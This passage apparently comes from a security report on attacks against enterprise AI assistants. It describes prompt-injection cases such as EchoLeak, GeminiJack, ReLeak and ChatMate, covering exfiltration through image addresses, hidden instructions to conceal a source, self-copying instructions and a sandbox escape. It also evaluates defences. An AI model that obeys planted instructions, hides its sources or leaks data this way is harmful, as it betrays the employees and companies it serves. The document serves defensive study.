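The finished report then spread the attack to the next report. Måløy removed the original document and attached only the altered first-quarter report to a new drafting session. Copilot halved the figures in the second-quarter draft and added the hidden instructions again.

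The attack works only if someone uses Copilot to draft or edit a document and Copilot reads the hostile file. The user can attach the file, or Work IQ, the part of Copilot that finds relevant material, can select it from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage. In Måløy's test, Copilot searched OneDrive for a quarterly report and also picked up the hostile file, a market analysis stored outside the folder that held the other sources. An outsider might get such a file into OneDrive by emailing it to an employee who saves the attachment, but Work IQ would still have to select it as relevant. Each further copy requires someone to start another drafting or editing task that uses an altered file.

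Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on March 31 and made two changes, corresponding to the two countermeasures described above. It first blocked the wording of Måløy's original instructions, then moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy said the whole chain worked the next day on GPT-5.6 with modified instructions, and this type of attack still worked on the day he published. He withheld the full text of the instructions and did not report any use of the attack against a real company in his disclosure.

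Måløy argues that blocking particular wordings can't solve the problem, because a model can't detect hostile text without processing it. A company could stop this disguise by using ordinary software to remove text that readers can't see, but an attacker could then put the same instructions in visible text in a long appendix that few people read.

Copying removes several of the write-only attacker's disadvantages. The new file comes from an employee, may go into a folder that outsiders can't write to, and is a natural source for the next quarter's report. Chang and colleagues found that an earlier worm's emails were almost never retrieved, but employees will look for an altered quarterly report because it has real content. A company that traces the false figures may stop at the employee's file, since the original document was never part of the later session.

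How far the instructions spread depends on how often employees reuse each altered file. If they use it in $m$ later drafting sessions, and Copilot obeys and copies the instructions in a share $s$ of them, each carrier produces on average

$$R=m\times s$$

new ones. When $R$ is below 1, the expected total, including the first carrier, is $1/(1-R)$. In an invented example, employees use each report in three later drafts and Copilot copies the instructions 20% of the time. Then $R$ is 0.6, and the average outbreak ends after 2.5 files. At 40%, $R$ is 1.2, and the number of altered files can keep growing until somebody notices the wrong figures.

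## Whether an attacker who sees no answers can get data out

A write-only attacker can steal data without seeing the assistant's answers, but the planted text has to make the assistant, the employee's browser or one of the vendor's background services send a request containing the data to a server the attacker controls. Researchers have done this several times with assistants that Microsoft and Google sell to companies.

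### How a request can carry a secret

When a browser loads an image from a website, it sends the image's address to the site's server. The address can contain extra text after the site's name, and the server usually logs it. If an assistant's answer includes an image whose address ends with a password, the browser sends the password to whoever runs the server as soon as it displays the answer. The server doesn't need to have an image, and the employee reading the answer might notice only a blank space.

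A link can carry data in the same way, but somebody has to click it. Assistants that can run code, create files or send email have other ways to make a request.

An assistant can leak a secret even if a rule stops it from adding text to addresses, because it can request addresses the attacker wrote in advance. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) also describes ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT in which the attacker supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT spelled out the data by requesting one address per character, so a ten-character code would take ten requests.

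### Four requirements

Data can leave in these ways only if the attacker has all of the following:

- Retrieval: the retriever returns the planted text for a question that somebody asks.
- Obedience: the assistant follows the instructions in that text.
- Secrets within reach: the assistant can read something worth stealing when it does so.
- An outward channel: a request carrying the data can get to the attacker's server.

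For exfiltration, success given retrieval therefore combines three chances:

$$s=o\times w\times c$$

Here $o$ is the chance that the assistant obeys, $w$ is the chance that it can then reach something worth stealing, and $c$ is the chance that the data gets out. In a hypothetical example, the retriever returns the attacker's email for 5% of relevant questions, and the assistant obeys it 20% of the time. The assistant can reach a secret in 30% of those cases and always has a way to send it. The attack then works on 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.003 of relevant questions, so 2,000 such questions a month would produce an expected six leaks. If the vendor closes the channel, $c$ is zero and so is the expected number of leaks, however often the assistant obeys.

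An attacker's chance of reaching a secret depends on what the person using the assistant is allowed to open, and companies often let employees open more than they intend. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the AI security company Zenity, says he has seen many cases in which agents revealed important information to employees who should not have had access to it. Outdated sharing settings, public links and overly broad groups can cause this. These cases came from excessive permissions, not planted documents, but planted instructions could reach the same files if they took effect in such an employee's session.

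Labels on sensitive files can fail as well. People Matters reports that Copilot summarised emails marked confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite policies meant to protect them. Microsoft says it has fixed this.

### EchoLeak: an image that loads through Teams

According to Fortune (2025), researchers at Aim Security spent about three months reverse engineering Microsoft 365 Copilot. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that they found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, but waited to publish the details until June, after Microsoft had fixed it.

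The attack began with the outsider's email described earlier. The assistant retrieved the email because it covered a range of subjects, and its wording got it past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions.

An outsider can't name a secret without knowing it exists, so the researchers had the model choose the most sensitive material in its input. Ravia writes that this could include the whole chat history, anything Copilot had fetched from the employee's mail, files and Teams chats, and details that Copilot loads automatically, such as the user's and company's names. The attacker would get whatever happened to accompany the employee's question, which might be a salary list or something of no value.

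Getting the data out took the most work. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed some less common ways of writing a link. In the first version of the attack, the employee had to click the link. The researchers then switched to an image, since browsers load images automatically. This failed at first because Copilot's page had a content security policy that listed the sites from which the browser could load images, and the attacker's server wasn't on the list.

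But the list included many of Microsoft's own services, some of which fetch content from other sites on request. The researchers found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A similar service in Teams required no invitation. The browser could therefore send the data to Microsoft, as the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server would pass it on to the attacker.

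The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer didn't cite it as a source. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack as a chain of bypasses involving the classifier, the link filter, automatic image loading and the Teams service. The attacker needed every bypass to work.

Researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. But the employee still has to ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email. In Ravia's account, the attack starts when the employee asks about a matching subject, although Fortune's description of Copilot scanning mail in the background makes it sound as if the attack would start by itself.

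SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers didn't need to do anything. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

### GeminiJack: a search on the attacker's behalf

In June 2025 Noma Security, the company that found ForcedLeak, discovered a similar flaw, GeminiJack, in Google's Gemini Enterprise and reported it the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine. GeminiJack also affected Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud service that companies use to build search tools. Google had fixed the flaw by December 2025, when Noma described it publicly.

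The planted email, invitation or shared document took effect when an employee's search retrieved it. As SC Media explains, Gemini would then run another search for the attacker, such as one for emails from the sales department, and append the results to the address of an image on the attacker's site.

The extra search gives a blind attacker more control over what they steal. An attacker using EchoLeak could take only what Copilot had already gathered or loaded for the conversation. With GeminiJack, the attacker used planted instructions to choose what to search for in the company's connected data sources. The attacker had to guess what kind of material the company would have, which is easier than guessing what one employee will be reading.

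One image request could carry a password or the main terms of a contract, but not a whole mailbox, because servers limit the length of a web address, often to several thousand characters.

SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that Noma attributed GeminiJack to an architectural weakness in enterprise AI systems. If Noma is right, fixing one product's image handling leaves the cause in place, and researchers who look for other ways to get data out should find them, as happened with Copilot.

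### ReLeak: three more channels

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team that had found EchoLeak became part of Cato AI Labs. On December 3, 2026, Cato AI Labs disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. Each starts with an email from an outsider, which Copilot retrieves while handling an employee's ordinary request. The employee never has to open the email.

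Microsoft had changed its defences since EchoLeak. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot wouldn't carry out direct instructions from the email but would follow ones that looked like legitimate requests. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft's protections against injected instructions didn't stop any of the three attacks.

In one attack, which again used images, Copilot put confidential information into an image address. The browser loaded the image automatically, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched it from the attacker's server. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, points out that SearchLeak had used a similar channel, although that attack needed a click. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by the time The Hacker News (2026) reported it in June. Cato reported its own attacks to Microsoft between July 29 and August 20, so a fix for one use of Bing evidently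 left another available.

Another attack got data out without the browser loading anything. Copilot created a file containing a link with confidential data in it and saved it to OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's servers then followed the link while processing the new file in the background. The researchers got this to work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Antipov reports that the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file.

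The last attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs that Copilot writes to do calculations or build documents. It runs them in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic can enter or leave the sandbox, but Cato's researchers got around the restrictions and sent data directly to an outside server. The flaw's severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6. Agents that companies build with Copilot Studio and Agent Builder can also use the code interpreter, though nobody has confirmed that they had the same flaw.

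| Attack | What sent the data out | Reported to the vendor | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The browser, through a Teams service | January 2025 | By June 2025 |
| GeminiJack | The browser, loading an image | June 2025 | By December 2025 |
| ReLeak, images | The browser, through Bing | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | November 15, 2026 |
| ReLeak, generated files | Microsoft's background file processing | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | November 11, 2026 |
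| ReLeak, code interpreter | A program running in the sandbox | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | September 17, 2026 |

The Bing channel stayed open for another 12 to 16 weeks, depending on when in that period Cato reported it. The code interpreter's flaw lasted four to seven weeks. Faisal (2026) notes in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft made the fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but they also could not patch the flaws themselves in the meantime.

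The three attacks work independently, so an attacker could try several channels in one email and would need only one of them to be open, although Cato didn't demonstrate all three together. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another attack, in which data left through Copilot's preview of HTML, the code that web pages use. Microsoft has since patched that channel.

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, and that Copilot's new abilities create new ways for data to leak. Cato sells security products and benefits when companies worry about this, but the history supports their conclusion. Two of the three ReLeak channels used Copilot's ability to create files and run code, which EchoLeak had not needed.

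### ChatMate: from one document to a conversation

In all these attacks, the attacker writes the instructions in advance and waits for data to arrive. ChatMate, which the research group Rubrik Zero Labs disclosed on August 6, 2026, let the attacker talk to Copilot.

*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack in which an employee asks Copilot about a malicious document. Hidden instructions in the document make Copilot run the attacker's code in its code interpreter. Copilot normally refuses to run code that probes the sandbox, but the researchers disguised theirs as a harmless task. Copilot occasionally inspected the disguised code and declined to run it.

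Once the code ran, the researchers gained full administrative rights inside the sandbox, escaped to its host machine, and opened a connection to the attacker. The attacker could then ask Copilot a question, read the complete answer, and decide what to ask next. Copilot answered using the employee's access to company data, and the employee didn't have to do anything more. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 and is separate from the one Cato found in the same interpreter.

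Lahav calls this remote prompt execution. He doesn't claim that adaptive control of an assistant is new, since Reprompt's server could already choose each instruction based on Copilot's previous reply. But Reprompt relied on Copilot's normal ability to contact the internet, while ChatMate created its own connection from an environment that was supposed to have none. The published account of Reprompt also doesn't show a person holding an open-ended conversation with the victim's assistant.

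An attacker who succeeds with ChatMate is no longer write-only, because they can query the assistant and see its answers even though the company never gave them an account. They can ask which secrets exist instead of guessing. They could also plant another document, ask Copilot a relevant question and check whether its false claim appears in the answer.

The attacker still can't see the assistant's answers at the start. In Lahav's scenario the employee is already asking about the malicious document, so the demonstration doesn't show that a retriever would pick it out of a large store. Breaking out of a sandbox also takes much more skill than writing a false policy memo. The write-only model therefore describes the first stage of an attack like ChatMate well, but a company can't use it to estimate the damage after that stage succeeds.

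Even a one-way channel can help an attacker learn what employees ask the assistant. The data EchoLeak could expose included chat history, which contains the employee's actual questions. An attacker who received some of it would learn how people at that company phrase their questions and what they call their internal systems, and could use the same wording in the next planted document.

### What an attacker can rehearse

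The researchers published these attacks because they worked. Failed attempts usually aren't published, so the number of published attacks is weak evidence of how often a typical attempt succeeds. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the EchoLeak email for questions on various subjects, but he doesn't give a rate. A company can conclude that each of these attacks was possible, but it can't estimate $o$ or $w$ from them.

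The researchers could also query the product while they developed their attacks. Cato used AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt, according to Antipov. Rubrik's team ran commands inside the sandbox to find out how Microsoft had built it. A write-only attacker can't do either with the target's assistant.

An attacker who cannot query a company's assistant or see its answers can do both with their own copy. Anyone willing to pay for a standard workplace assistant can set up a small organisation, fill its mailboxes with invented messages and practise on it. This stays within the threat model because the attacker never queries the assistant they intend to attack.

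Practicing on their own copy of the product helps an attacker with some of the requirements much more than others. An outward channel in a vendor's standard product is usually the same for every customer, so one that the attacker finds in their copy will probably work elsewhere until the vendor fixes it. If the target company has the same model and filters, its assistant should mostly follow the same planted instructions too. Retrieval results carry over less well, as with any surrogate, and the attacker learns almost nothing from practice about which secrets a particular employee can open.

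Outsiders have less to practise on when a company builds its own assistant. But the company then has to find for itself the channels through which data can leave, without years of testing by outside researchers or a vendor that can fix every customer's copy at once. Microsoft, for example, closed each ReLeak channel for all its customers on a single day.

### Whether anyone has used these attacks

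Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers. When Cato disclosed ReLeak, it said it knew of no affected customers or real attacks. Varonis presented SearchLeak as a proof of concept.

Press coverage doesn't always distinguish demonstrations from thefts. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a campaign to steal data from victims. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) states that GeminiJack "allowed attackers to exfiltrate" company data. *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* (Paganini, 2025) makes a similar claim in its headline, but the article itself says only that the flaw could have exposed such data. Someone counting incidents from headlines would probably include all of these.

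Microsoft's denial is also stronger evidence than Cato's. Microsoft runs the servers that passed on the data in EchoLeak, so it was in a good position to look for signs of earlier use. Cato can't see the traffic of most companies that use Copilot, and its statement means only that it hasn't heard of an attack.

Victims might not have noticed a theft. With EchoLeak, the attacker's email could stay unread, and the assistant's answer wouldn't cite it. With ReLeak's generated files, the request came from Microsoft's servers minutes after the employee had finished, so the company's network logs would probably not show it. The absence of reported thefts is therefore weaker evidence that none happened than it would be for ransomware, whose victims find out.

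It is still some evidence, but criminals may have had easier options, since a stolen password gives access to the same mailbox and doesn't depend on a rare flaw. Finding these flaws used to take a lot of skilled work, as Aim's three months on EchoLeak suggest. Cato has since used AI agents for part of that work, and attackers can do the same.

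## Which defences hold against a write-only attacker

A company can stop a write-only attack when text enters the store, when the assistant retrieves it and writes an answer, or when data is about to leave. Restricting the assistant's permissions works well against data theft and harmful commands. The assistant needs no special permissions to give a false answer, so the company has to catch the text that causes it earlier, in the store or among the search results.

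### Controlling what enters the store

The most direct defence is to have a reviewer approve each document before the system indexes it. This can stop the attacker from achieving any of the three goals, because a document outside the index can't affect an answer. A reviewer would easily spot the string of nonsense in a GASLITE passage, but might not spot a false payment limit in an ordinary memo without knowing the real one. The reviewer also has to see the plain text that the model will receive, since a Word file can hide instructions in white type.

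Approval takes a lot of time. If a company receives 500 emails and tickets a day and each review takes two minutes, reviewers need almost 17 hours a day. Approval therefore works better for policies and reference pages, which change rarely, than for emails and tickets.

Automatic screening is cheaper, but some of the obvious methods don't work. One common filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Mohanty and colleagues cite a test on Natural Questions in which this filter, given one planted text and one genuine one, would rate the planted text as more suspicious only 25% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A language model had written the planted texts, so they read more smoothly than the genuine ones.

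A source label records who wrote a document and is stored apart from its text, so an attacker can't forge it by typing a department's name at the top. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that mail servers can often verify a sender's address. The system can then rank outsiders' documents lower or show the label next to the answer.

Source labels protect a company only if they are accurate. Mohanty and colleagues' defence, TriShieldRAG, drops any passage with a trust score below 0.35, and an approved source adds 0.45 by itself, so a genuine page with the right label always passes this step. A supplier's false document also passes if an employee moves it to an approved folder and the system relabels it as approved. In their experiments, the researchers labelled the planted documents as poisoned, which they admit is unrealistic, because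 a company that could identify those documents would already have solved the problem.

Labels also have to follow text when people copy it. Costa and colleagues describe a label that lists everyone who could have written part of a document. If a buyer pastes a supplier's paragraph into a wiki page, the page's label should name both the buyer and the supplier, but ordinary copying and pasting loses the record of who wrote the paragraph.

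A company can also keep outsiders' text in a separate index. The assistant would answer questions about company policy from the internal index and search the outside index only when an employee asks about mail or tickets. An outsider's email about payment limits could then never compete with the real policy. Mohanty and colleagues suggest something similar, filtering by source during the search instead of afterwards, but they haven't tested it.

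A separate index for outside text does not protect against a contractor who can edit the wiki. It also doesn't help when the employee's task is to process outside text, as in ForcedLeak, or to compare it with internal documents, because that comparison requires both indexes.

### Three filters with one blind spot

Most published defences work on the search results. Permission trimming keeps some planted text out of them, while injection classifiers and model training make the assistant less likely to follow planted instructions that remain. Others are designed to identify false passages.

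TriShieldRAG has three stages. The first checks for signs of a planted document, such as repetitive wording, stock phrases about verified records, or an exact copy of the user's question. The second scores each passage by its source label, its search score and how many words it shares with the other passages. The third gives the remaining passages to three models from different companies and accepts an answer if at least two of them give it.

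Mohanty and colleagues tested the defence with Zou and colleagues' planted texts, five for each question. On Natural Questions, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 1%. They then removed the copied question from each text and added an ordinary title. All 500 altered texts passed the first stage, and the attack succeeded for 62% of questions with the defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, the rates were 85% with the defence and 86% without it.

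The first stage had produced almost all of the original improvement by recognising the copied question. A write-only attacker doesn't know the user's exact question and can't copy it, so their documents would probably pass this check even if the attacker had never heard of TriShieldRAG. We can therefore infer little about such attackers from the 1% result. The 62% result is closer to their situation, although it still depends on five texts written for a known question.

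Mohanty and colleagues also measured how the last two stages perform on their own, by choosing how many of the five passages were false.

| Planted passages out of five | Attack success | Average agreement among the three models | Questions (out of 100) where the system discarded a genuine passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
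| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The two stages fail together because both depend on the same search results. Planted texts that make the same claim share many words, so once there are enough of them, the second stage trusts them more than genuine passages. Mohanty and colleagues had expected this to happen when planted texts made up half of the results, but it happened at 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. If the three models then disagree, the system discards the least trusted third of the passages, which may include the only true one, and asks the models again. Using models from different companies doesn't help much, because they all read the same false passages.

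TriShieldRAG can need six model calls for a question that would otherwise take one. It also sometimes discards good evidence when nobody is attacking, as the first row of the table shows.

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, tested another three-layer filter and found a similar weakness. Its default version cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 3%. When the attacker reworded the question instead of copying it, the attack succeeded 32% of the time, or 15% with the third layer always switched on. In that layer, a model checks whether each passage contradicts what it learned in training, which adds 16 to 19 seconds per question. The layer keeps a passage when the model isn't sure, so it would probably do little to protect a private payment limit.

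### A guarantee that needs a genuine majority

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, offer a mathematical guarantee, but only under certain conditions. Their filter runs the question through a separate encoder model, first alone and then with each retrieved passage, and records how each passage shifts the encoder's internal numbers. It subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds the geometric median of what remains:

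$$c=\arg\min_x\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x-z_i\rVert$$

Here $z_i$ is the remaining shift for passage $i$, and $c$ is the point with the smallest total distance to all the $z_i$. The filter drops passages that differ too much from $c$ and from their nearest neighbours, and passes on at most half of the results, rounded up.

The ordinary median works the same way with single numbers. If three passages give a payment limit of £5,000 and two false ones give £50,000, the median is £5,000, while the average is £23,000. The two false values can't move the median, however extreme they are. But if a third passage gave £50,000 instead of £5,000, the median would become £50,000.

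With one planted passage among ten, attacks succeeded 3% to 11% of the time with RAGSentinel and 24% to 65% without a defence, depending on the attack, the model and the question set. With two planted passages, attacks against RAGSentinel succeeded less than 14% of the time. With four or more, the assistant began to give the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. RAGSentinel roughly doubled response time, to about a second, and reduced accuracy by 0 to 15 percentage points when there was no attack.

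The guarantee holds only if fewer than half of the retrieved passages are planted, which is least likely on subjects the company has written little about. Suppose the assistant retrieves ten passages, and a stranger's email contains six short passages about changing bank details. If the company has 20 good passages on the subject, those will probably fill most of the ten places. If it has only one, all six planted passages will probably be retrieved and form a majority. Limiting how many passages can come from one sender would help, but an attacker could get around the limit by writing from several addresses.

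Even four planted passages out of ten could defeat the defence at such a company. The other six might be one correct passage and five on loosely related subjects. The guarantee requires planted passages to be a minority, which they are, but it also requires the genuine passages to shift the encoder in a similar direction. Passages on different subjects may not do so, and the only correct passage could look like the outlier.

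The defence also requires false passages to be clearly separate from true ones, and Quan and colleagues don't claim that they always are. Changing a single figure, such as an account number or a payment limit, may not separate them enough. Mohanty and colleagues describe a test of another system, RAGShield, in which changing one amount in a document left the old and new embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.999. RAGSentinel uses a different measure, so it might do better.

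### Wrong answers that a defence creates

All these success rates can hide new errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran each question four times, with and without planted text and with and without a defence. This let them count both the false answers that a defence prevented, $P$, and the ones it introduced, $J$. The net reduction is

$$N=P-J$$

One defence tested was a version of TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and then tries to resolve conflicts. On HotpotQA, with one planted passage per question, it prevented the attacker's answer on 20 of 100 questions but introduced it on 20 others, so the attack still succeeded on 60. Counting only the prevented attacks would suggest that TrustRAG had stopped a third of them.

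That comparison used string matching, which counts any reply containing the attacker's answer as a successful attack, even if the reply rejects that answer. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 replies that had changed and confirmed 16 of the attacks TrustRAG appeared to prevent, but only 6 of those it appeared to introduce. By their reading, TrustRAG helped, though less than the count of 20 prevented attacks suggests.

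The test for a successful attack also affected which defence looked best. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, string matching found the attacker's answer in 46 replies from TrustRAG and 42 from KeywordAgg, a defence that extracts keywords from each passage separately and combines them. When a language model judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer, it counted 7 for TrustRAG and 20 for KeywordAgg.

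The easiest defence to add, an instruction telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence, made things worse. When Dahal and Xiong added it, the share of replies that endorsed the false answer rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions.

The judge's verdicts matched those of human readers on only 64 of 95 replies, counting "uncertain" as a disagreement. The judge also could not determine whether TrustRAG had answered correctly on 147 of 200 harmless HotpotQA questions, so it is still unclear how much TrustRAG reduces accuracy on harmless questions.

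Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that make the assistant decline to answer when the search scores show unusual patterns. On HotpotQA, two of them caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage per question, but none of 96 with five. One likely reason is that a planted passage no longer stands out when the others are planted too.

### Limiting what outside text can affect

Information-flow control starts from the assumption that hostile text will reach a model, and limits what that text can affect. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives each piece of data a label. One part says whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything made from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Chloe can read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev can read another,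 a summary of both is for Ben and Chloe only:

$$\{A,B,C\}\cap\{B,C,D\}=\{B,C\}$$

Ordinary software checks the labels before the assistant uses a tool. It can require that untrusted data played no part in the decision to act, or that every recipient of a message has permission to read its contents. An injected command can't override these checks, because no language model performs them.

Like Biba's low-water mark, this would soon leave an assistant unable to do anything, because it reads untrusted text all day. FIDES avoids much of the problem by storing such text in variables that the main model can pass along without reading. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The main model fetches the emails, a second model with no tools summarises them, and the main model sends the summary without reading it. A hostile email could spoil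 the summary but couldn't change who receives it. If the main model needs to know something about the emails, such as whether one requests a meeting, FIDES can limit the second model to answering yes or no, so the answer can't contain a command.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its rules switched on. When nobody was attacking, FIDES completed fewer tasks than the ordinary agent: 59% versus 75% of office tasks, 41% versus 70% of travel tasks, 53% versus 99% of banking tasks, and 48% versus 93% of messaging tasks. Some of these failures were intentional, since many banking tasks involve following instructions in a file. Others happened because GPT-4o made mistakes with variables. With o1, a stronger model that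 is now also old, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, also keeps untrusted text in variables but is stricter. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES may read a variable and accept tighter limits afterwards. The paper puts the loss in completed tasks for this kind of defence at up to 30%, but the CaMeL results mentioned earlier suggest it can be much smaller.

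The same paper argues that such comparisons are unfair, because real agents without these controls often have to ask a person to approve important actions. Its own agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when it plans. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. An employee can also vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, one approval of the email replaces ten separate ones, but a careless approval also covers any instructions an attacker has put in the email.

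Running the extra models costs money as well. *SPIDES* (2026) applies information-flow control to agents that use a web browser, and estimates that each task costs $0.37 to $1.42 with it and $0.17 to $0.66 without it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 33 of 41 defences added computing costs, and that most couldn't support tasks in which the agent must act on what it reads.

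Two details of FIDES matter more for a RAG assistant than these drawbacks. Costa and colleagues give a search of a corporate database as an example of a trusted data source. If the database contains customers' tickets, a command planted in one would also be labelled trusted. FIDES also doesn't normally check the assistant's replies to its user, so it would miss a false account number or an image address containing a secret, which is how EchoLeak sent data out. Costa and colleagues say that the checks can cover replies too, and a company using such a system against data theft would need to turn that on.

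### Keeping documents away from the model that answers

*Cordon-MAS* uses information-flow control to prevent false answers. One model reduces the retrieved documents to short factual claims. A second compares the claims, a third decides whether there is enough evidence, and a fourth writes the answer from the approved claims without access to the documents. Persuasive wording about outdated sources should therefore not reach the fourth model.

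Separating the models in this way worked better than warning a single model. On two collections, telling an ordinary assistant to look for contradictions reduced attack success only from 34% to 24%. Its reasoning sometimes identified a contradiction, but its answer still endorsed the false claim. *Cordon-MAS* reduced attack success to zero on the same questions. Across five collections, it reduced the average from 27.5% to 2.1%, though in one collection the rate was 2% in the first sample and 26.5% in a second.

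*Cordon-MAS* declined to answer 40% of questions when nobody was attacking, and cost 2.8 times as much as an ordinary assistant. It was right more often when it did answer, so its overall share of correct answers was only slightly lower, about 49% compared with 53%.

Its main check gives each claim a risk score,

$$R=I\,(1-S)$$

where $I$ is how much the answer depends on the claim and $S$ is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. The system rejects claims that score above 0.65. This again causes trouble where a company has written little. Suppose one genuine page gives a payment limit, two planted documents agree on a false one, and $I$ is 0.8 for each claim. No other document supports the true limit, so it scores 0.8 and the system rejects it. Half of the related claims support each false one, so those score 0.4 and pass.

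Tests confirm that the main weakness is planted documents that support one another, which got through the whole system 63% of the time. On a collection of scientific claims, five documents that presented a falsehood as a correction succeeded for 26% of questions, even after the researchers added a check against the model's own knowledge.

### Blocking outside requests

A company can stop data theft at the last step by allowing the assistant and the employee's browser to contact only approved servers. This works even if the assistant has obeyed the attacker, but it doesn't stop false answers or damage inside the company.

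Trusted services weaken the block because it usually checks only the first server a request reaches. An approved service that fetches content from other sites can pass the data on to the attacker, as a Teams service did in EchoLeak and Bing did in ReLeak. A rule about permitted recipients has the same gap if it treats such a service as part of the company.

Removing outside images and links from answers is safer, but employees then lose previews and clickable sources. Programs the assistant runs and servers that process its files in the background can still make requests, so every component that can make a request needs its own check.

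### Tracing a bad answer to its source

When somebody notices a wrong answer, the company has to find the text that caused it. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents a method for finding the exact words responsible. During normal use, the system records each question, the answer, and the passages the model received. After a complaint, it hides suspicious pieces of text one at a time and runs the question again. If the wrong answer disappears, the hidden text probably caused it.

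This method lets the company remove one false sentence and keep the rest of a useful document. It doesn't need access to the model's weights, so it works with a rented model. Cui and Liu tested it with five kinds of attack and six language models, and report that it strikes a better balance than earlier methods between finding the planted words and wrongly flagging others.

Tracing requires the company to keep detailed logs, which contain confidential text and need protection. Somebody has to notice the problem first, which is unlikely if the answer looks reasonable. Tracing can't recover stolen data, and removing the planted text may not end the harm. Mohanty and colleagues note that a system that saves answers for reuse can keep repeating a false one after the document is deleted.

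### What the attacker could know, and which goals each defence stops

A write-only attacker can't see which defences a company uses, and doesn't find out when a filter removes their document. But they can read published research and test their text against any defence whose code is public. The tests in which attackers knew the defence are therefore relevant to write-only attackers, though some are more relevant than others.

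| Defence | What the attacker knew in the test | Attack success | Could a write-only attacker know this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriShieldRAG | That it looks for a copied question | 62%, against 56% with no defence | They don't need to, because they can't copy the exact question anyway |
| TRIS | Its design, but not its settings | 15% with all layers on | Yes, but they would have to guess that the company uses it |
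| RAGSentinel | The full method, but not the encoder's outputs | Slightly higher, such as 11% instead of 8% | The method, yes; they might also guess the encoder, since the default is a public model |
| Cordon-MAS | How it compares claims | 63% for documents that support one another | Yes, and planting several such documents is an obvious tactic anyway |
| FIDES | The assistant's tools; the attack wasn't designed to beat FIDES | None | Yes, but knowing the rules shouldn't help if the labels are right |

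Researchers who got around request blocking could test their attacks on the real product, and a write-only attacker can do much the same with their own copy of it. Dahal and Xiong used attacks that were not designed to beat the defences they tested, so a better-informed attacker might do better.

| Defence | False answers | Harmful commands | Data theft | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before indexing | Stops those the reviewer recognises | Stops those the reviewer can see | Same as for commands | Staff time |
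| Source labels | Help people and filters judge a document | Help only if rules use them | Help only if rules use them | Careful records that survive copying |
| Separate index for outside text | Stops outsiders' text when the assistant searches only internal documents | Same | Same | Harder to compare outside and internal documents |
| TriShieldRAG | Little protection without a copied question | Untested | Untested | Up to six model calls per question |
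| RAGSentinel | Stops most while planted passages are a clear minority | Tested only for commands to give a false answer | Untested | Up to 15 points of accuracy, and about twice the time |
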